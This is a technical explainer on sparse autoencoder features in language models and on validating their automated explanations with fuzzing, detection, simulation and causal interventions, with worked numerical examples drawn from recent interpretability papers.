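# Validating explanations of sparse autoencoder features with fuzzing and causal interventions

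## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does an explanation of it claim?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name, called *features*. A single autoencoder may have more than a hundred thousand features, too many to inspect by hand, so a second language model writes a short explanation of each, such as "legal terms" or "parts of surnames". These explanations can be wrong, so researchers test them in two broad ways. They can check whether an explanation predicts where the feature is active in ordinary text, or they can change the feature while the larger model runs and see what happens to the output.

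### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at a given position after a given layer is the model's *internal state* there, written h. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, h has 512 entries.

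After the last layer, the model multiplies h by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product of h and a token's column is a single number, the token's *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Raising a token's logit by 1 makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to any other.

The same multiplication, applied to a state from the middle of the model, roughly shows which tokens that state already favours. Researchers call this the *logit lens*. They also apply it to a single direction to list the tokens whose logits that direction would directly raise. This ignores the later layers, which may represent the same thing differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT Neo model families.

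### Why single neurons make poor units

Neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes on the way to its result, are hard to name because most are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no short explanation of it could be both true and useful.

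*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hypothesis about why this happens, called *superposition*. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If the model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and those concepts interfere slightly with each other. The interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. But any one neuron will lie partly along many of these directions and respond to all of them. The hypothesis allows exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network may keep dedicated neurons for its most important or most frequent features.

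### The autoencoder and its equation

If superposition is roughly right, we should look for a list of directions that is longer than the number of dimensions, with any one state using only a few of them. Cunningham and colleagues searched for these directions with a network that has one hidden layer. The encoder takes h and computes one value per feature, replacing negative values with zero. The decoder then approximates h from those values. Training minimises the squared distance between h and this approximation, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values. The penalty makes the code sparse because every feature with a value above zero increases it.

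The result is a decomposition of the state, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write in slightly different letters as

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + e$$

- $f_i$ is the *activation* of feature i at this token: a non-negative number, usually zero, that gives the strength of the feature there.
- $d_i$ is the feature's *decoder direction*, a vector as long as h and the same for every token.
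- $b$ is a constant vector, the bias.
- $e$ is the *reconstruction error*, whatever part of h the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

Usage varies between papers. Many say "latent" for feature, and some use "activations" for the entries of h itself.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has just read the last word of "were forced to retreat", h has only three entries, and the autoencoder has five features, two of which are active. The feature for going back has activation 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so it contributes (3, 4, 0). The feature for military matters has activation 2 and direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), so it contributes (0, 1.2, 1.6). Adding both to a bias of (0.5, 0, −0.5) gives a rebuilt state of (3.5, 5.2, 1.1). If the true state is (3.6, 5.0, 1.2), the error e is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1).

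If this is the last layer and the vocabulary column for "from" is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the logit of "from" is 4.3. Because everything is a sum, the logit splits exactly into 3.5 from the going-back feature, 0.6 from the military feature, 0.25 from the bias and −0.05 from the error. (Real models also rescale the state before this step, which complicates the split.) Five directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions. The going-back and military directions overlap, so the military feature also pushes the state slightly along the going-back direction, which is a small example of superposition.

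Real autoencoders are much larger. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Marks and colleagues used 64 features for every entry of h, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9b. Fewer than 60 features were active at any one token in their autoencoders. The error term is not always small. It accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the state in the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, and some of what the model computes may well be in that remainder, where no feature describes it.

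The equation always holds because e absorbs whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so it cannot show that the features are the right ones. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that quite different lists of directions can accurately reconstruct the same states. The size of an activation is also partly a convention, since doubling a direction and halving its activation leaves the sum unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts features with neurons, which are part of the model's architecture. Features come from the person who trained the autoencoder, and any account of the model in terms of them is a hypothesis about its computation.

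### One explanation, three claims

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their method with a real feature. It is active in passages such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer, the language model that writes explanations, described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Shorten that to "words for going back". A reader could take the phrase to assert any of three things:

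1. The feature is active on text about going back, and not on other text. This is the *activation claim*.
2. The model needs the feature when it processes such text, so that its predictions change if the feature is missing. This is the *use claim*.
3. Turning the feature up makes the model produce text about going back. This is the *effect claim*.

The wording of an explanation does not show which claim is meant. The explainer was given passages on which the feature was active, which are evidence only for the activation claim. Anyone who deletes the feature to remove a behaviour, or amplifies it to cause one, is relying on the use claim or the effect claim.

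*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the activation claim a strict form. An explanation picks out a set of strings, and the claim is that the unit's activation is above zero on all of those strings and on no others. The explanation is therefore wrong if the unit fails to activate on text that fits it, or activates on text that doesn't. Ordinary language can make it hard to tell which strings fit. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003 (Huang and colleagues decide that it does), and it is no clearer whether "refund" is a word for going back.

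An apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found shows that an explanation can work better as an activation claim than as an effect claim. Most of the tokens that activate the feature are apostrophes, particularly at high activations, so "apostrophes" is a good but incomplete description of what activates it. The feature skips some apostrophes, such as those in "we'll" and "don't", which other features cover. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the model's internal state, the logit for "s", the token that follows an apostrophe in possessives and in "let's", fell the most. The model seems to use the feature to predict what comes after an apostrophe. "Apostrophes" is therefore wrong as an effect claim, because amplifying the feature should produce more of the letter s.

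Other features have effects that are easier to describe than the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues report a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9b that makes the model write words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. They call a feature an *output feature* when it causes an easily described property of the output.

### Encoded and used

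The gap between the activation claim and the use claim is an instance of an older distinction. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) separates information that is *encoded* in a model's internal state, meaning that an outside observer could read it off, from information that the model *uses* to make predictions. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a toy example. Suppose a state has three entries, equal to (2, 0, 1) on text A and (0, 0, 0) on text B, and the output is the sum of the second and third entries. The first entry distinguishes the two texts perfectly but has no influence on the output, so its information is encoded but not used. The second entry is zero on both texts, but raising it would raise the output. In an ordinary run, only the third entry accounts for the difference in output between the texts. Adding (1, 1, 0) to the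 state for B gives the same output as A without changing the third entry, so a successful manipulation can bypass the route the model normally takes.

To see whether the distinction matters in a real model, Antverg and Belinkov studied multilingual BERT, whose state for each word has 768 entries. They used three methods to rank the entries by importance for grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number. They then judged the rankings in two ways. First, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to read the attribute from the top-ranked entries. Second, they shifted those entries towards another value of the attribute and counted how often the model's word changed in that attribute alone, as when "makes" becomes "made".

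The most accurate probe generally used a ranking that assumed bell-shaped distributions, but a simpler ranking, based on differences between averages, usually worked better for editing the model. For grammatical number in Spanish at layer 12, shifting 80 entries from the simpler ranking changed only that attribute in 40% of predictions, compared with 16% for 140 entries from the first ranking. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

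Some of that contrast probably comes from the classifier, which tended to memorise which words carry which label. The result also depends on how the entries are edited. Shifting the top 50 entries for Spanish gender at layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were wrong in exactly the intended way. Setting the same entries to zero made 1% of predictions wrong, none in the intended way. A researcher who had only tried setting them to zero might have concluded that the model did not use those entries. These numbers come from neurons in a 2018-era model, so they do not carry over to autoencoder features, even if the distinction does.

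### Which test bears on which claim

*Fuzzing* tests the activation claim by having a language model use the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. It doesn't change the model under study, so an explanation can score perfectly even if the model never uses the feature. Testing the other two claims requires interventions. *Ablation* removes a feature while the model runs, which provides evidence about the use claim. *Steering* adds a multiple of the decoder direction to h, which provides evidence about the effect claim if someone also compares the resulting text with the explanation. Without that comparison, a large change in the output shows only that the direction has some effect.

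Two statistics quantify these comparisons. The *KL divergence* between two predictions p and q is $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$ over all tokens t. It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under p. Researchers use it to measure how much an intervention changed the model's predictions. A *rank correlation* measures how similarly two scores rank the same features. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

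Ranking features by fuzzing score may not give the same order as ranking them by the result of an intervention. The encoder determines when a feature is active, but the effects of its activity depend on the decoder direction and every later layer, and the explainer normally has access to neither.

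## How is an explanation written, and how does fuzzing score it?

Fuzzing scores explanations that have already been written. In the standard pipeline, the explainer writes an explanation from passages on which the feature is active. The *scorer*, which may be another copy of the same model, applies the explanation to other passages, and the fuzzing score measures how often the scorer judges them correctly. The explainer never receives the score, so scores affect the wording only when researchers use them to choose between explanations, revise them or train the explainer.

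### Collecting the activations

Writing and grading an explanation both require a record of where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues ran the models they studied on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large public collection of training text, split into stretches of 256 tokens. At each token, they recorded which features were active and how strongly.

A feature that is never active on this text cannot get an explanation. In the autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9b, an average of 30% of the features in a layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. This is partly because the stretches were short. With 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5% were never active. The share also fell, to 1%, when the text came from the Pile, a collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, even with stretches of 256 tokens. An autoencoder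 with 16,000 features for the same model had fewer rare features. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because the larger one learned more features specific to its training data.

The explainer and the scorer need different passages, because otherwise an explanation could score well by describing only the examples it came from. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the paper's Delphi software library, describes a sampler that splits each feature's passages into one set for writing the explanation and another for testing it. A full test uses 100 activating passages in addition to those given to the explainer, so average scores tend to leave out the rarest features.

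### What the explainer reads

The explainer in the main experiments was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. For each feature, it read 40 passages of 32 tokens. Double angle brackets marked the active tokens, and a list after each passage gave their activation strengths.

The explainer's instructions are to find patterns in the marked text and describe them briefly. The explainer may ignore uninformative passages, but it must not mention the brackets or list several possible explanations. The last line of its answer contains the explanation. The prompt also includes a few solved examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The activations for "over the moon" are 5, 6 and 9, and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

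This format suits a feature that responds to one clear pattern. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, the explainer must fit both into one short description or leave one out. Passages of 32 tokens also hide any pattern that depends on text before the passage. Paulo and colleagues expected to miss these long-range features but accepted this because longer passages would require either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive explainer.

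Most other details of the prompt made little difference. Paulo and colleagues compared versions by their median fuzzing score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The standard prompt scored 0.76. Leaving out the activation strengths gave 0.75, and having the explainer reason step by step took much longer but still gave 0.76. Using 10 passages instead of 40 gave 0.73, and using 60 gave 0.75, so going beyond 40 did not help.

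The choice of explainer mattered more, up to a point. Llama 8B scored 0.70, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.75, about the same as Llama 70B. A human who wrote explanations for 100 features also scored 0.75. Explanations with similar fuzzing scores can still differ on simulation, an older score described below, where the human explanations did better, with a median of 0.36 compared with 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B.

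### Which passages to show

The passages that activate a feature most strongly should give the explainer the clearest examples, but most of the feature's activations are weaker and may follow a wider pattern. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 passages to show the explainer. They took only the strongest, drew at random from all activating passages, or sorted the passages by strength into equal groups, called *quantiles*, and drew the same number from each.

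Sampling from quantiles gave a median fuzzing score of 0.77, random sampling gave 0.76, and using the strongest passages gave 0.73. These differences are small compared with the spread between features. With quantile sampling, the middle half of the explanations scored between 0.69 and 0.87.

Scores for individual features can differ by more than the medians do, and either kind of explanation can score higher. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9b is most active on text about buffers. Given the strongest passages, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, whether physical, chemical or digital. Given passages from across the whole range, it described buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the title character of a television series. The weaker activations apparently include words that only share some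 letters with "buffer". The narrow explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and the wider one scored 0.95.

A feature in layer 32 shows the opposite problem. When the explainer was given the passages that activated the feature most strongly, it wrote that the feature responds to descriptions of food and of events involving food, often with leftovers. That explanation scored 0.89. When it was given randomly chosen passages, it wrote a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57, not much better than guessing. The explainer missed the pattern because the wider sample contained too many weak or unclear examples.

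An explanation written from only the strongest passages can be too narrow, while one written from the full range of activations can be too vague. The narrowness is easy to overlook if the test also uses only strong activations. The narrow buffer explanation would probably do well on such a test, because "Buffy" would rarely come up. Paulo and colleagues therefore tested every explanation on the full range. Explanations written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting text on which the feature is inactive, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened.

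An explanation that leaves out "Buffy" is incomplete as an activation claim, but it isn't obvious that an explanation should account for weak activations. EleutherAI, the research group of three of the paper's four contributors, remarked in a July 2024 blog post that weak activations tend to have less to do with the "true" feature, especially in smaller autoencoders. Someone who only wants to know what a strong activation means may prefer the narrower explanation.

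### Fuzzing step by step

The name "fuzzing" comes from software testing, where programmers feed a program malformed inputs to find its weak points. In the scoring method, the malformed inputs are passages with the wrong tokens marked.

The scorer receives the explanation and five passages in random order, each with some tokens marked with double angle brackets. The scorer's instructions include a warning that any number of the passages may be mislabelled. A passage counts as correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. The scorer answers with five digits, 1 for each passage it judges correct and 0 for each of the others.

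One solved example in the prompt uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The passage "Patriots «tight end» Rob Gronkowski" gets a 1. The passage "LSU «defensive» end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks «to the»" gets a 0 because, although it names a football position, the marked words "to the" have nothing to do with positions. The scorer has to check the marked tokens as well as the subject of the passage.

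There are two ways of producing the wrongly marked passages, and they do not test quite the same thing.

In the 2024 post, EleutherAI took these passages from text on which the feature is active. The researchers sorted the activating passages by strength into ten equal groups, or *deciles*, and drew seven from each. They marked five of the seven correctly. In the other two, they marked tokens on which the feature is inactive, using the average number of marks so that the count would not reveal which passages were marked incorrectly.

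Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features with their explanations and scores, describes a later version of fuzzing. This version takes the wrongly marked passages from text on which the feature is not active at all. It marks the same proportion of tokens as in the activating passages, chosen at random.

For the explanation "words for going back", a wrongly marked passage under the 2024 method might be "«were» forced to retreat". The passage fits the explanation, so the scorer has to notice that the mark is on the wrong word. Under the later method, the passage might be about frozen pizza, with the mark on "snacks", and a scorer could reject it from the subject alone. The later method is therefore usually an easier test of whether an explanation identifies the right token, though it also checks whether the explanation rules out unrelated text.

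Paulo and colleagues do not fully explain how they made their wrongly marked passages. They used 100 passages on which the feature was inactive, which matches Neuronpedia's description. They also say that, for a feature for web addresses, the scorer sees either marked links or marked text that is not a link. But the solved football examples in their prompt look more like the 2024 method, since a wrong mark can appear in a passage on the right subject. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

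### A worked score

The main experiments tested each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. Each prompt contained five passages, so testing one explanation took 40 prompts. Drawing equally from the deciles gives weak activations as much influence on the score as strong ones.

Neuronpedia gives the formula for the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

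- $P$ is the number of correctly marked passages, and $TP$ is how many of them the scorer accepts.
- $N$ is the number of wrongly marked passages, and $TN$ is how many of them the scorer rejects.

Suppose the scorer accepts 80 of the 100 correctly marked passages and rejects 72 of the 100 wrongly marked ones. The average of the two rates, 0.80 and 0.72, is 0.76. Paulo and colleagues report the same median for their standard prompt, so with a typical explanation in their study, the scorer got about one in four judgements wrong.

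Averaging the rates prevents a scorer from doing well by always giving the same answer. The 2024 version had 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones. A scorer that accepted everything would be right on 71% of them but would score only 0.5, because its two rates would be 1 and 0. In the later experiments, explanations assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51, and the middle half scored between 0.45 and 0.57. The vague explanation of the food feature scored 0.57, and about a quarter of the randomly assigned explanations scored at least that high.

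Explanations with the same score can fail in different ways. A scorer that accepts all 100 correctly marked passages but rejects only 52 of the 100 incorrectly marked ones also gets 0.76. All its mistakes are wrong acceptances, which suggests that the explanation is too broad. If the scorer accepted 52 of the correctly marked passages and rejected all 100 of the others, the explanation would more likely be too narrow. Anyone who wants to improve an explanation needs both rates, because the average doesn't show which kind of mistake the scorer made.

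Sampling adds some uncertainty to the score. With 100 passages of each kind and independent judgements, a score of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between 0.80 and 0.95 for the buffer feature is much larger than this error. A difference of 0.02 between two explanations of one feature could easily be due to chance, although the same difference between medians over hundreds of features would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

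The score also depends on which model is the scorer. For the same explanations, the median score was 0.76 with either Llama 70B or Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scorer, and 0.70 with Llama 8B. A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong or that the scorer could not apply it, so explanations need to be compared using the same scorer.

### Detection and simulation

In *detection*, the scorer gets an explanation and five unmarked passages, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues used the same 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for detection. The scorer doesn't need to locate the active token, so an explanation can score well if it describes the right kind of text but the wrong word in it. Fuzzing can favour an explanation that identifies the right tokens but describes too little of the context in which they activate the feature.

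EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier that sorts text into activating and non-activating, and describes its errors in terms of recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of activating text that fits the explanation. *Precision* is the share of text fitting the explanation that activates the feature. Consider a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers "stop" everywhere else. "Stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses "won't stop".

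*Simulation* is an older scoring method than fuzzing and detection. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 wrote explanations for GPT-2's neurons. A language model reads the explanation and a passage and predicts how active the neuron is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

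Suppose a feature's true activations on the four words "were forced to retreat" are 0, 0, 1 and 5, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10 (these numbers are invented). The simulator missed the weak activation and predicted twice the true value for the strong one, but the correlation is still 0.98 because correlation ignores overall scale and the prediction peaks on the correct word, "retreat".

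Researchers have usually run simulation on passages where the feature is active, giving extra weight to those that activate it most strongly. This favours explanations with high recall. A simulator given the explanation "the word stop" would predict activity on every "stop" and could still get a high correlation, because few test passages would contain "stop" without activating the feature.

Paulo and colleagues argue that for sparse features a yes-or-no judgement captures most of what simulation measures. A feature is zero at almost every token, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. Much of the rest is the difference between weak and strong activations, which fuzzing does not measure. Simulation can also require more precision about location. For example, one feature was explained as responding to web addresses containing query parameters, and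 this explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to accept marked links and reject other marked text, but in simulation it had to predict where in each address the feature was active, which the explanation did not specify.

Cost was a major reason for developing the newer scores. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates for scoring each feature on 100 passages with Llama 70B.

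| Score | What the scorer does | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation | 19,600 | $676 |
| Detection | Judges whether the feature is active in the passage | 17,000 | $588 |
| Simulation, all at once | Predicts the activations at all tokens together | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | Predicts the activation at one token after another | 496,900 | $18,700 |

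A test on 200 passages, like the one in the worked example, would cost about twice as much. The cheaper form of simulation also needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not make available. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scorer, fuzzing would cost about $6,200 per 100,000 features and token-by-token simulation about $219,000. Using the stronger model made little difference to fuzzing scores but raised simulation scores somewhat.

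*Embedding scoring* is cheaper still, at about $50 per 100,000 features. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the score reflects whether the explanation is closer to the activating passages than to the others. The advantage of quantile sampling depends partly on which score is used, since the median embedding score is 0.70 for explanations written from the strongest passages and 0.68 for those written from quantiles.

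### Using scores and activations to improve explanations

The simplest way to use a score is to write several explanations for a feature and keep the one that scores highest. In the examples above, this would keep the wider explanation for the buffer feature and the narrower one for the food feature. That explanation then needs another test on new passages, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck.

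Revising an explanation against its scores does not guarantee a better result. In the post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, an agent that revised its explanations using scores reached 82%, compared with 84% for the Delphi pipeline and 58% for human interpretability researchers, who could try out prompts and steer the model. The post treats this as weak evidence that the features themselves may limit the scores, since they may have no simple description. The human result differs from the one in Paulo and colleagues, where human and automated explanations scored about the same. One possible reason is that people who steer a model learn about a feature's effects, which a test of activations does not measure.

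Another approach is to look for text that would show an explanation to be wrong. Random passages rarely do this. If the explanation is "the word stop", a random passage is unlikely to contain "stop", so it is unlikely to reveal that the feature also needs "don't" or "won't". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses *close negatives*, which are sentences similar to the activating ones but on which the feature is inactive. For example, if "please stop the car" fits the explanation but does not activate the feature, the explanation is too broad.

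Ma and colleagues also replace the one-line explanation with a structured one made of components, because a feature may respond to more than one thing. Their explainer refines these explanations over several rounds using a branching search. They report that both changes improve the explanations and that close negatives reveal biases in existing methods.

Delphi has an option that uses similar evidence, again based on the feature's activation, before there is an explanation to score. According to EleutherAI's documentation, the software searches for non-activating passages similar in meaning to the activating ones and includes both kinds in the explainer's prompt. The example settings allow up to 15 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones.

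*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the explainer. The training signal is how strongly a feature activates on new text written from a candidate explanation. This differs from fuzzing, in which a scorer judges marked tokens.

Their explainer reads no example passages. It receives the feature's decoder direction, which the researchers add to its internal state at a placeholder word in the prompt, after scaling the direction to match the size of that state. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also train a model to write explanations from decoder directions, and report that this works on new features and on separately trained autoencoders. To get a starting point, He and colleagues first trained their explainer to reproduce explanations from Neuronpedia. They then improved it as follows:

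1. For each of several thousand new features, the explainer writes six candidate explanations.
2. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate.
3. The researchers run the texts through the model under study. A candidate's score is the highest activation of the feature on any of its four texts.
4. The best candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is normally the highest-scoring candidate among those that fall at least 15% below it, so that the explainer learns from plausible mistakes.
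5. Training on these pairs makes the explainer more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the rejected one.

The researchers then repeated the process with the improved explainer. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the initial explanation was "references to naval ships and their specifications". A language model wrote ten sentences from this explanation, and none activated the feature to at least half its highest recorded value. After the first round, the explanation mentioned shipbuilding, naval history and the fates of ships, and 80% of the new sentences reached that threshold. After the second round, it described the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including their cancellations and fates, and all of the new sentences reached the threshold.

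He and colleagues call this success rate *generative accuracy* and measured it on 300 features held out of training. For layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, it was 58% for their explainer, 34% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 56% for explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain over the default explanations shows that the signal works, but generative accuracy is close to the quantity that the explainer was trained to increase. To limit this problem, the researchers used different prompts for training and evaluation. The small lead over Claude suggests that a strong model reading ordinary examples can do almost as well as the trained explainer.

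The training signal also ignores any activating text that an explanation leaves out, because it rewards the explanation if at least one of the four texts activates the feature strongly. An explanation of the buffer feature that mentioned only chemical buffers might earn a high reward while missing "Buffy" and most other cases. Fuzzing would count those omissions, because its test passages come from the full range of activations.

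He and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they varied the number of candidates per feature. Going from two to ten raised generative accuracy but lowered a score for how well the explanations described the feature's effect on the model's output. They suggest that choosing the candidate with the highest activation favours explanations that name specific triggers and lose the broader meaning. Similarly, the first round of training raised a score for predicting the feature's activations by about 20 percentage points, but raised the score for its effects by only 5.

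## How much does a high fuzzing score show?

Fuzzing scores broadly match human judgments of which explanations are good. Paulo and colleagues had people grade explanations against passages on a four-level scale, from unrelated to the text up to describing the tokens on which the feature is active. The graders assessed 81 explanations on 700 passages, with at least five passages per explanation. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the average grades, the highest of the five automated scores.

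| Score | Rank correlation with human grades | Rank correlation with fuzzing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | – |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Surprisal scoring checks whether an explanation helps a language model predict the text of activating passages. Simulation and detection scores have a correlation of only 0.44, while fuzzing scores correlate well with both, probably because the fuzzing task overlaps with each of the other two.

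With only 81 explanations, the 95% interval around 0.69 is roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be partly due to chance. The grades also measure how well an explanation fits a given passage, so an explanation would not get a lower grade for fitting plenty of other text too.

Fuzzing also separates real explanations from worthless ones. The median score was 0.76 for explanations from the standard prompt and 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations. When Paulo and colleagues ran the pipeline on an autoencoder with random, untrained weights, the median was 0.55. Neurons also scored well below trained features. So a score near 0.5 is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but it is less clear what a score of 0.9 shows.

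### Right token, wrong context

The explanation of one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9b scores 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The feature is mostly active on "is" in text such as "This is needed because Magento", where Magento is software.

In fuzzing, the scorer recognises the marked word "is" as a linking verb and accepts the passage. Detection has no marks, and nearly every English passage contains a verb that could fit the explanation. The scorer rejected the passages about Magento and correct syntax, and accepted one about a neuroscientist's opinion of some research. The explanation identifies the kind of token but hardly narrows down the context, and this barely lowered its fuzzing score.

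The web-address explanation, which scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, has a different weakness because it doesn't say where in an address the feature is active. Which score is fairer depends on the use. The simulation score seems too harsh if a reader wants to know what kind of text activates the feature, since the explanation tells them that. It is much less informative for predicting the activation at each token.

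Low scores can also be misleading. An explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly identified the word "plus" in sentences about installation costs and potato bread. Its embedding score was only 0.43, because those sentences have little in common with the wording of the explanation.

Paulo and colleagues address this by using more than one score. An explanation with a high fuzzing score and a low detection score usually needs more context. Comparing the two scores works for someone inspecting a single feature, but an average fuzzing score over thousands of features does not show how many of them have this problem.

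### Rare features and false alarms

A fuzzing test contains equal numbers of correctly and wrongly marked passages, but most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text that Paulo and colleagues collected. When a feature is that rare, an error rate that looks acceptable in a balanced test can produce far more false positives than true ones.

The scorer in the earlier worked example accepts 80% of the correctly marked passages and mistakenly accepts 28% of the others, for a score of 0.76. Suppose someone uses the explanation to search 100,000 passages, and the feature is active in 0.1% of them.

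- The feature is active in 100 passages, and the scorer flags 80 of them.
- The feature is inactive in 99,900 passages, and the scorer flags 28% of them, or 27,972.
- Of the 28,052 flagged passages, 80 are right, which is about 0.3%.

As a formula, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.80}{0.001 \times 0.80 + 0.999 \times 0.28} \approx 0.003$$

A flag therefore raises the chance that the feature is active from 0.1% to 0.3%.

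This assumes that error rates for marked tokens also apply to whole passages, which may be wrong. Searching unmarked text is closer to detection than to fuzzing. A scorer calibrated for common positives may also accept passages more readily than it would in a search. If the 0.1% is a share of tokens rather than passages, up to 3.2% of 32-token passages could contain an active token, which would raise the share of correct flags to only about 9%.

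A better explanation makes more of the flags right, but the fuzzing score barely reflects this improvement. Suppose the feature is active in 0.1% of passages and the hit rate stays at 80%. If the false alarm rate falls to 1%, the score rises to 0.895 and about 7% of the flags are right. If it falls further, to 0.08%, half the flags are right, but the score only reaches 0.90. A test with 100 wrongly marked passages can't tell these two cases apart, since the expected number of mistakes is one in the first case and there would probably be none in the second.

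*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tested explanations in a setting where false positives hurt the model's performance. The researchers used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a component's output from its input. They replaced its features' true activations with ones that a language model predicted from the explanations. The predictions were too imprecise to replace even 20% of the features while preserving performance. Matching the distribution of the predicted activations to that of the true ones helped considerably, but the result was still no better than replacing the component's entire output with zeros. The researchers attribute the poor results mainly to explanations that were not specific enough, which caused many false positives.

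Fuzzing is still useful for comparing explanations. Using equal numbers of positives and negatives is efficient, because a random sample of text would contain almost no positives. False alarms on unrelated text matter a great deal to anyone using an explanation to predict when a feature will be active. They matter less to a researcher who sees that a feature is active and then looks up its explanation, because that researcher isn't searching for rare passages.

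### Easy negatives and similar features

Random passages seldom contain the cases most likely to expose a mistake in an explanation, as with "the word stop". Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as larger autoencoders learn rarer and more specific features.

Their suggested remedy is to take negatives from text that activates a similar feature, meaning one whose decoder direction points nearly the same way. If a feature is active on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour on plural nouns in medicine, the explanation "plural nouns" scores well against random text but poorly against the neighbour's text. Paulo and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish between highly similar features.

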